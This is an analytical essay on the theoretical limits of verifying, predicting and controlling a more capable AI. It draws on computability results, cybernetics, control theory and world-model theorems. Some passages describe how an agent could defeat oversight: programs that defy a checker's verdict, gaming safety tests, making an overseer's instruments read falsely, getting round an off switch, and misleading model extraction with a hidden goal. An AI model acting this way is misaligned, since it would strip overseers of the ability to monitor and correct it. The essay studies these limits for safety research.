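Even a gatekeeper with a precise rule faces a limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint that builds on classical results, works out this limit in detail. In its setting, an AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper may study the code for as long as it likes before deciding whether to run them. Pérez-Acle treats three rules separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe; what it publishes must not depend on a secret; and it must eventually answer every request.

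The gatekeeper uses rulebooks in which every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. For the first rule, one rulebook can cover all the violations, since the evidence is just the number of steps a program takes before it opens the safe. But no rulebook can cover every safe program without also covering an unsafe one, because no finite record can establish that a program will never open the safe. For secrecy and for answering, no rulebook can cover exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violators. For example, if one version of a report stops producing output while the other continues, an observer can't tell whether the first has finished or is only slow.

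One of his programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but certifying that it will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle also shows that each rulebook fails to certify a safe program of about its own length. The program searches for evidence by which the rulebook would certify it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook never certifies a harmful program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and harms nobody.

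A gatekeeper can often work despite this. It needs a list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones, and it may reject other safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, rejects any it can't prove safe. Rule-writers can help by requiring something a program visibly does. A finite record can confirm that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never leaks".

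His simulations suggest that hard cases are rare when nobody is trying to create them. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, 30.2% passed a test of 8 steps, 2.9% passed a test of 16 steps, and 0.2% passed a test of 32 steps. None of the unsafe programs passed a test of 128 steps or more, whereas the Goldbach program passed a test of a million steps. These rates are for random programs, and a program that a capable agent writes to pass the test could be much more like the Goldbach program.

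### How complex must a predictor be?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a result closer to the position of a limited overseer. His predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and guesses the next digit. It has unlimited time and data, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

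A simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a billion random digits followed by endless zeros is very complex, because a program that produces it must contain all the random digits. But a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first billion digits.

No simple predictor can learn every complex sequence, though. For any predictor p, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what p predicts:

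x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

The predictor p gets every digit wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n. It follows that

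K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. So a predictor that can handle everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

This doesn't prove that an overseer can't predict a machine smarter than she is, for two reasons. First, she only has to predict the machine she has, not every possible agent of a given complexity, and it may be as easy to predict as the endless zeros in the respects she cares about. Second, complexity in Legg's sense isn't intelligence. A billion random digits are complex but can't do anything. A short program that learns chess by playing itself for long enough could become very strong, and the result would still count as simple if a short program can reproduce it. However, Legg says his results also hold for measures of complexity that include computing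 time, which are probably closer to what people mean by capability.

Legg also proves that although powerful predictors exist, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved about them beyond a moderate level of complexity. The theorem states that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. An overseer might therefore have a sufficiently powerful predictor and be unable to prove that it is powerful enough.

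### Computations without short cuts

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without stopping, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this method is useless for almost any real machine.

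Even when a program must finish by a deadline, there may be no quick way to find out what it will do. The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in time that grows as n³, where n is the length of the input, but not in time that grows as n². A fast method that could always predict the answers of slower programs would solve these problems quickly, so no such method exists.

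Pérez-Acle adapts the proof to checkers that permit or forbid other programs. Suppose that programs may run for at most T steps, and that a checker is meant to determine whether any given program will open a safe in that time. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. It opens the safe if the verdict is that it won't, and stays idle if the verdict is that it will. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict, the checker is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on this program, about as long as running it would take. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole time was right at every deadline, and the other seven were always wrong.

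He derives a similar limit on memory. A checker that is right about every program using up to m bits of memory must itself use nearly m bits.

Both limits apply to checkers that are never wrong and never abstain, and both depend on a program that contains the checker. Such a program becomes more realistic as the capability gap grows, because an agent far more capable than its overseer may well be able to model how she will judge it. But the agent would also need a reason to defy the forecast. Someone who knows when her neighbour expects her to leave for work usually leaves at that time anyway.

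### Could an agent foresee its own decision?

The theorems leave open that someone might find a safety test for one particular superintelligence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to rule this out with what they call the self-prediction argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a sufficiently intelligent agent had a safety predictor, it could use it to predict with certainty the results of its deliberations about whether to do harmful things.
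3. So no such predictor can exist.

They have no proof of premise 1, but they find it intuitive. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think nobody can know the result for sure without doing the weighing. A scientist with a good enough brain scanner could in principle foresee whether a diner will choose pasta or ratatouille. But calculating the choice from the scan would take far more work than making it, so the scanner wouldn't save the diner any deliberation. They think this limit comes from the nature of reasoning, not from a quirk of human psychology.

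Premise 1 may be true of the full result of deliberation but false of particular features of it. Someone can be certain that the product of two large even numbers is even without calculating any of its digits. Similarly, a safety predictor only has to establish that a decision falls within some acceptable set. If the agent is seriously wondering whether to hurt people, it is deliberating about that very feature, and the premise has some force. But an overseer would want an agent for which that question is already settled.

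A stricter version of the argument would use Pérez-Acle's contrary program. An agent that looks up its own safety certificate and does harm if it finds one can't have a correct certificate. But an agent can read a correct forecast that it will be harmless and remain harmless without contradiction. So this version rules out certificates only for agents that would do harm on finding one, and a sound predictor would not certify those agents anyway.

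Premise 2 depends on the claims that a safety predictor must be simpler than the agent and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use anything sufficiently simpler than itself. Developers might try to avoid this problem by hiding the predictor, or the agent's own source code, from the agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that is unable to learn one fairly simple thing. Developers might instead use a predictor that is more complex than the agent but not intelligent, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard as purely hypothetical. Chess endgame tablebases are similar to such a predictor, because they are enormous tables that list the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces and have no goals or plans, but nobody has anything comparable for an agent that acts in the world.

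The argument concerns only certainty, so it doesn't apply to a predictor that gives probabilities. Probabilities don't help with the other theorems if the predictor must still do well on every possible program, even if it may use randomness. Legg points out that a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always output the digit rated less likely, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. Pérez-Acle shows that anyone with a randomised checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time on each program could turn it into one that is always right, which is impossible. But the theorems don't rule out a predictor that is badly wrong only about rare programs. An overseer who relies on such a predictor needs some reason to think that her agent isn't one of those programs.

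### Systems that change, and towers of supervisors

In the results so far, the program stays the same while the overseer judges it, but an advanced AI might rewrite itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), also a preprint, asks whether a safety certificate could still hold afterwards. It represents self-modification by a rule, Φ, that turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). For a safety property P, it asks whether x and Φ(x) either both have P or both lack it.

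Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under three assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program x whether x keeps its status (having or lacking a property P) after a rewrite. The first assumption is that the effect of the rewrite depends only on what x computes. The second is that a program that never outputs anything lacks P both before and after the rewrite. The third is that the rewrite turns at least one program that has P into one that doesn't. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

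He infers that even if people know that a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after its next rewrite. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, P is the property of giving an answer to every input, and the rewrite removes the answers to all inputs except one. Any program that has P will lose it, so anyone who knows that a program has P also knows that it won't have P after the rewrite. No algorithm can decide whether a program has P to begin with, but that already follows from Rice's theorem.

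The inference does hold for some other rewrites. Suppose that P is the property of answering question A correctly, and that the rewritten program answers A however the old one answered question B. Then knowing that the old program has P doesn't help, since it reveals nothing about B. What people can certify therefore depends on which rewrites they allow. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can escape the theorem by permitting only a small, fixed set of changes, at some cost to the system's ability to improve itself. (Whether a system could prove its own successor safe is a separate problem, connected with Löb's theorem.)

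He also considers a tower of supervisors, in which a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. This is his model of scalable oversight, the family of methods that let weaker overseers judge stronger systems, usually with help from other AIs. He argues that a weak supervisor can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so the system could behave well there and badly everywhere else. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor, so nobody certifies the top supervisor, however many are added.

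The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor can run any program and rewrites itself in ways that could make it fail. Gumbau Mezquita argues for the first assumption but gives no good reason for the second. Developers could keep the supervisor's code fixed while letting the supervised system change. They would still have to trust the supervisor, but they could study it for as long as they liked without worrying that it would change.

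The argument against weak supervisors assumes they see only how the system responds to a finite set of inputs. A supervisor that can read the code may notice that the system treats those inputs differently from others. It could also demand evidence from the system. Research on interactive proofs shows that a weak checker can sometimes verify the claims of a much stronger party it doesn't trust.

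## Does control require a model of the thing controlled?

An overseer who can prove nothing about a machine might still control it. Sailors steered ships long before anyone had equations for waves. But premises 2 and 3 together imply that nobody can control a thing without a model of it. Defenders of this claim often cite theorems from cybernetics, the study of regulation in animals and machines, and from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. Most of these theorems require much less than a full model. The main exception concerns a controller that must be able to reach many different goals.

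### Matching responses to disturbances

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states a thing can be in. According to his law of requisite variety, a regulator can cancel disturbances only if it has enough distinct responses to match them.

Suppose that a pointer rests at 0 on a dial marked from 0 to 7. A disturbance moves it to one of the eight positions, each equally likely. Finding out which one takes three yes-or-no questions, so the disturbance has 3 bits of variety. A regulator sees the new position and has two possible responses, or 1 bit: it can leave the pointer alone or turn it back by one. This is the best it can do:

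| Disturbance moves the pointer to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator turns it back by | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointer ends at | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The pointer ends at one of four equally likely positions, so 2 bits of variety remain. No rule for choosing responses could do better, because each response sends different disturbances to different positions. At most two disturbances, one per response, can therefore lead to the same final position, so eight disturbances lead to at least four final positions. The regulator would need eight responses to return the pointer to 0 every time.

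*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives a general formula, which holds when variety is measured in bits:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, V(E) is the variety that reaches the outcome, and K is the variety the system absorbs without the regulator's help. For the dial, K is zero, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits reach the outcome.

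The calculation for the dial relies on the fact that no response sends two disturbances to the same place, so it doesn't show that nobody can control a superintelligence, even if the superintelligence could do more things than its overseer has responses for. Suppose the regulator can instead push the pointer back until it hits a peg at 0. This single response works from all eight positions, so the regulator needs no variety and doesn't even have to look. Many ordinary safeguards are like the peg. A roof doesn't need a separate response to each raindrop, and a circuit breaker cuts the current whichever appliance has the fault. The encyclopedia entry mentions a bacterium that copes with many kinds of food and poison using only two actions, making random movements more often or less often.

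The law also counts outcomes without distinguishing acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. If positions 0 to 3 are safe and positions 4 to 7 are dangerous, a regulator that can either leave the pointer alone or turn it back by four can keep it in the safe half every time. Two bits of variety still reach the dial, as the law requires, but all four remaining positions are safe. If control means keeping effects within a chosen set of outcomes, this regulator has complete control with two responses.

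An overseer can manage with few responses if one of them works against almost anything, or if she can tolerate a wide range of results. But a capable agent might take away these advantages, for example by finding a way round an off switch that would otherwise work against almost anything it did.

Ashby didn't think a regulator had to know everything about a system. Psych Safety's summary of his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes his interest in the "very large system", which is too big for anyone to specify fully and which people must regulate without ever knowing it completely.

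### How much observation can help

Without the peg, the regulator has to see the pointer before it can choose a response. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much such observations can be worth. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), they measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, H, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to find out its state. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a garden sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller observes first. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

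ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that open-loop control could achieve, and I(X; C) is how many bits of information the controller has about the system's state. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

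The dial illustrates this bound too. Turning the pointer by a fixed amount without looking leaves its position just as uncertain, so ΔH_open is zero. A regulator that detects only whether the pointer is on an odd or an even number has 1 bit of information. It can remove 1 bit of uncertainty by turning the pointer back when it is on an odd number, as in the table. If the regulator can use the peg, ΔH_open is 3 bits and the regulator needs no information.

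The bound applies to a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak because it guarantees only that some strategies obey the limit. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg broadened the analysis from entropy to convex cost functions, such as penalties that rise more and more steeply as an error grows.

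The bound gives an overseer more reason to worry about the machine's speed and honesty than about whether she understands it. If the machine takes a million important actions between two of her inspections, she can't correct what she hasn't seen, except with measures that work without observation. And if it can make her instruments show the same reading whatever it does, they give her no information about its behavior, however many she has.

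But a person can have information about a system without having a model that could predict it. A guard who watches a single warning light has at most 1 bit of information, and may not know what the light is connected to.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that a controller needs a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They wanted to show that controlling something, such as the traffic around an airport, requires building a model of it.

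In Conant and Ashby's set-up, S is the state of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and R is the regulator's response, such as an instruction from the control tower. Together, S and R determine the outcome, Z. The regulator follows a rule, written p(R|S), that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of Z as low as possible.

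The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could choose whichever outcome is more common overall a little more often. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers their entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. In any given state, therefore, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.
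2. If the regulator uses several responses in the same state, it can drop all but one without changing any outcome. This leaves a rule with exactly one response for each state.

The simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex".

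This is much weaker than the paper's title. A function can discard almost all the information in its input. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it may even be constant, giving the same response in every state. On the dial with the peg, for example, the simplest optimal regulator always pushes the pointer back. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the system, but nobody could learn anything about the disturbances by watching it.

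Another objection, from AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, since the regulator's rule is p(R|S). The regulator doesn't have to infer the state, and could satisfy the definition just by copying it. An overseer of an advanced AI would usually have to infer the AI's state from incomplete evidence, so the theorem leaves out most of the overseer's problem.

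The theorem's measure of success is also odd. Conant and Ashby begin by discussing a set of good outcomes, but their theorem measures success by low entropy, which means the outcomes vary little. By that measure, a heating system that kept a bedroom at exactly 50°C every night would be a perfect regulator. The mathematician John Baez couldn't even tell exactly what the theorem assumed and concluded, so he wrote out his own guess at it.

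People still take the title of Conant and Ashby's paper at face value. *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Conant and Ashby the view that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, a philosophical paper, notes that cognitive scientists cite their theorem as if it proved mathematically that agents need internal models.

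Wentworth has proposed a repair that resembles an exam. A student reads a textbook and may copy notes onto one card before she sees the question, which she must then answer using only the card. She only has to write down one answer if the question is always the same, but much more if it could be about anything in the subject.

In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives information X about the system and stores a summary, M. It then receives further information, Y, which determines its task. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that whenever two values of X justify different beliefs about the system, the best response to at least one task differs between them. Wentworth shows that the smallest summary that allows the best possible performance is then equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given X.

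This is a model in a much more ordinary sense, but the regulator needs one only because its storage is limited and it doesn't know in advance which task it will face. An overseer who will only ever have to decide whether to switch a machine off already knows the task, so this reason for needing a model doesn't apply.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends the original idea in a different way. It shows that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model, even if it seems to work without one. This sense of "model" may be too broad to help the argument about superintelligence, since any overseer who succeeded by simple means would automatically count as having one.

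### What a thermostat has to model

A typical household thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below one level and off when the temperature rises above a slightly higher level. It has no information about the weather, the walls or the people in the room.

Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation, because it acts only after the temperature has started to go wrong. They consider it primitive and argue that it can never remove all variation, since some error must come first. A cow has a similar mechanism in its brain, but nerves in its skin also set off a response to an icy wind before its blood has cooled.

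Over a longer period, however, an error-controlled regulator can reduce the error to zero, and control theorists have worked out what it must contain to do so. The best-known version of their result is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

Control theorists distinguish the controller from the plant, which is the thing it controls, and from the outside source of disturbances. For a thermostat, the plant is the room and its heater, and the weather is one source of disturbances. According to *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, the internal model principle is roughly that a system that fully adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the thermostat to explain that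 the controller has to copy the outside source, not the room.

A simplified example shows how this works. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target temperature, u the controller's adjustment to the heating, and d a constant push from the weather:

dx/dt = −x + u + d

Suppose a cold spell would leave the room 5 degrees too cold if the controller did nothing, so d = −5. One kind of controller responds in proportion to the current error, with u = −4x. The room settles where −x − 4x − 5 = 0, which gives x = −1. It stays one degree too cold because this controller acts only while there is an error.

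Another kind of controller keeps a running total, q, of the error x, so that dq/dt = x, and sets u = −4q. The total stops changing only when x is zero. The room therefore settles at exactly the right temperature after some overshooting, and q stays at the value that makes u cancel the cold.

The running total is the internal model of a constant disturbance, because it too keeps its value over time when there is no error. The controller contains no description of the room, and it would still reach the target if the owner improved the insulation or bought a stronger heater. But to cancel the effect of an outdoor temperature that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a component that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

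*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) states the requirement more precisely: the controller must contain all the unstable dynamics of the source, roughly the patterns that don't die away by themselves. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) explains that engineers can split the work into two parts. They build a model of the outside signals into the controller and make sure the controller and the plant are stable together.

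The stability part does require some knowledge of the plant. A thermostat wired backwards would turn the heating off in a cold room, making the room colder. But engineers may not need a detailed model. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) describes a method for designing controllers from data without first identifying a model of the plant. The method still requires knowledge of what generates the disturbances, and the paper leaves completely unknown generators for future work.

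The internal model principle has critics too. A system that outputs zero whatever happens would regulate perfectly without any internal model, so Francis and Wonham's theorem also requires the regulation to survive small changes in the system. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls one assumption in a later version, by Wonham and Hepburn, "rather difficult to motivate". A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of another version, asks whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. The reply is that it more or less does, but that Wonham claims the assumptions hold naturally for working controllers.

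None of this applies to the ordinary on-off thermostat, because it doesn't hold the temperature exactly constant but lets it drift between two levels, which is good enough for most people.

Under the internal model principle, an overseer may be able to control an AI while knowing little about how it works if the AI is the plant, meaning the system being controlled. If the AI is instead the source of the disturbances, exact control would require her to have a copy of whatever generates them, which a large capability gap would probably prevent. An agent with goals of its own seems closer to a source of disturbances. It is also harder to control than a source like the weather, because the principle assumes that the source doesn't react to the controller, and an intelligent agent could change its behaviour when it saw how the overseer was responding.

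An overseer might do better to give up on exact control. Sliding-mode controllers usually need a known limit on the size of a disturbance, which can be much easier to find than a model of its source. Similarly, an overseer who was sure of the limits of what an agent could do might not need to know what it would do. But she would need a reliable estimate of those limits, and one of people's main fears about a superintelligence is that it would have surprising abilities.

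### Controllers with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must contain if it can reach many goals, unlike a thermostat, which has only one. Their result is the strongest theorem supporting the view that control requires a model.

They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as visiting several states in a certain order. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals it has to complete in sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. (This is a regret bound, where regret means the shortfall from the best possible performance.)

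Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n greater than 1. Suppose that P is 0.3 and that the agent has a failure rate of 0.2 on goals up to depth 101. The estimate is then within about 0.07 of the truth. If the failure rate is 0.9, the estimate is about as accurate when the goals go up to depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it does a tenth as well as possible on very long tasks.

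The method gives the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot is pushing a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. A researcher has it choose between two buttons. Pressing the red one means it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes. Pressing the blue one means it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A good agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. It switches at about k = 30, so the researcher can learn that the door opens about 30% of the time without looking inside the robot.

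Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can be optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also warn that their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

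*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. For these agents δ must be below ½. Otherwise an agent could choose between the red and blue buttons by tossing a coin, which would always give it at least half the best possible chance of success and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't act at random, simpler goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, at a rate of log n / n.

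The extension to partly hidden environments is limited to goals about the true state of the world, which an agent can reach without realising it. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it might not need to know anything about the world behind its observations.

These theorems are about an agent and its surroundings, but we can apply them to an overseer by treating the machine as part of her surroundings. If she could steer it towards almost any sequence of results, nearly as reliably as anyone could, her choices would encode an accurate predictive model of how it responds. This supports premises 2 and 3 for a demanding kind of control. But this argument assumes that the way the machine responds doesn't change over time, which is false of a machine that learns.

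Many people get what they want from a more knowledgeable agent without this kind of control. A taxi passenger in a strange city doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because she would do badly if she had to bet immediately on how often a particular street was blocked. She still reaches her destination because the driver has the model of the city that she lacks.

Richens and colleagues hope their method could help overseers who know less than the agent they supervise. An overseer could extract the agent's model of the world and use it to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when the overseer would need it most.

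The method would be hard to use on a superintelligence, however. It requires the agent to pursue whatever goal the researcher gives it, including strange ones about doors and buttons. An agent with a hidden goal might choose its answers to mislead her. A description of the real world would also contain far too many probabilities to recover one by one. And even from a perfect model of the agent's surroundings, she could not learn what the agent is trying to do.

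### Choosing what to hold steady

A thermostat can be simple because people have already decided that the room's temperature is what matters and found an instrument that measures it. An overseer of a powerful AI might want to hold human welfare steady, but she has no such instrument for measuring welfare.

A thermostat on a sunny wall can leave the rest of the room cold even when its control loop is working correctly and its own reading stays at the target. Its owner needs to know how that reading relates to the temperature where she sits, and more information about the heater would not help.

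An overseer has the same problem with any substitute measure, such as the number of complaints about a system or its score on a safety test. The problem is worse if the agent benefits from a good reading. A child could warm a thermometer with his hand more easily than he could warm the house, and a capable agent may find it easier to change the measurement than the thing the overseer cares about. She might not need a model of most of the agent's thinking, but she would need to know the ways it could affect her instruments, and she is likely to miss more of them as the capability gap widens.

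## Are prediction, modelling and control equivalent?

The argument that prediction, modelling and control are equivalent combines six claims, because each of the three would have to guarantee the other two. Two of these claims are false, one is true but nearly trivial, and three hold only under certain conditions.

### Forecasts and models without control

Being able to model or predict something doesn't guarantee control over it, because control also requires a way to act on it. Astronomers model the motion of the Earth and Moon so well that they can predict an eclipse decades ahead to within a minute or so, but they can't delay it. Similarly, a club player facing the chess engine Stockfish can be almost certain that she will lose, but knowing this doesn't help her win.

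Even someone who can act on a system may find a good model too slow to use. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) discusses this problem for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences quickly grow into large ones. Models that predict these systems can require too much computation to use for control in real time. Reinforcement learning can instead learn to control such a system directly from data.

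Prediction requires a model, but the model can be as crude as a bus timetable. Babylonian astronomers predicted possible eclipses from a cycle of 223 lunar months, as far as anyone knows without a geometrical theory of the Sun and Moon. According to the theorems from control theory, controllers need a detailed model mainly when they can reach many different goals.

The two remaining claims are that a model makes prediction possible and that control requires prediction. A single equation is enough to test both.

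### A system that is easier to hold than to forecast

The logistic map is a rule for changing a number x, between 0 and 1, one step at a time:

x′ = r·x(1 − x)

Here x′ is the next value of x, and r is a fixed number. Biologists have used the rule as a simple model of an insect population, with x as its size relative to some maximum. When r = 4, the map is chaotic.

Suppose an observer knows the rule exactly and measures the starting value with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. Writing x as sin²θ shows how fast the error grows. The next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. After 33 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand.

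So a perfect model of how a system works doesn't guarantee long-range prediction. It does allow short-range forecasts and some statistical ones. For example, x spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9 in the long run, from almost any starting value.

Now suppose the observer wants to keep x at 0.75. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But a small deviation d becomes about −2d at the next step. If x starts at 0.751, it is 0.748 after one step, 0.742 after three and 0.949 after eight.

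She can prevent this if she can make small changes to r. Near x = 0.75, raising r by s raises the next value of x by about 0.75 × 0.25 × s, or 0.1875s. To cancel −2d, she needs 0.1875s = 2d, so s must be 32/3 times the deviation d. At x = 0.751 she sets r to about 4.0107, and the next value is almost exactly 0.750. She then measures x again and makes another correction.

The same instrument can be far more useful for control than for forecasting. If its readings may be off by 0.0001, a forecast fails after about 13 steps. But when she controls x, an error of e in a reading leaves x only about 2e from its target at the next step, and she then takes a new reading. She can therefore keep x within about 0.0002 of 0.75 for as long as she likes. She has to predict only one step ahead, and all she needs to know about the map is how a deviation grows near 0.75 and how x responds there to a change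 in r.

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general version of this method in 1990. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that chaotic systems typically contain infinitely many unstable repeating motions, and an operator can try to keep the system in any one of them with small corrections. In a system with a stable repeating motion, equally small changes would barely alter its behaviour. The sensitivity to small changes that ruins forecasts can therefore make control easier. Experimenters soon used the method on a physical system without equations for it, and switched it between two repeating motions at will.

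The operator may have to wait for the system to wander close enough to the target before she acts, as in the version that *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) describes. If she could change r by at most 0.02, x would have to come within about 0.002 of 0.75 by itself, which would typically take several hundred steps. She could be confident that this would happen without being able to predict when. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found that small pushes could shorten the wait by steering a chaotic system towards its target, even with noise. According to course notes from Caltech, holding the system there requires only an analysis of small deviations from the target.

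Controlling the source of the chaos can also be enough. In *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017), a logistic map makes a larger system chaotic, and applying the method to the map steadies a six-dimensional system.

Some tasks require longer forecasts. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to control a simple three-variable system whose path traces two wings and switches unpredictably between them. They could keep a simulation of it on one wing by adding small pushes, and control was more effective when they used longer forecasts. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* reports that with long enough forecasts they kept it on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time. Miyoshi and Sun hope eventually to reduce weather disasters this way, but they warn that extreme events might occur without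 a switch between wings.

Control therefore does seem to require prediction, but only of how the system will respond until the next correction can take effect. That may be much shorter than the period over which someone wants to control the system.

### When there is no short cut

Chaos prevents the observer of the logistic map from predicting it far ahead because she can't measure the starting value perfectly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram drew attention to a different obstacle, which he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by working through its steps.

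The logistic map with r = 4 isn't irreducible in this sense. Its value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ is the starting value, so someone who knew θ exactly could calculate the value at step 1,000 without calculating the steps before it.

Wolfram's best-known candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which recolours a row of black and white cells at each step. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. An observer can know the rule and the starting row perfectly, but nobody has found a general short cut for working out the middle cell's colour after, say, a million steps, or proved that none exists.

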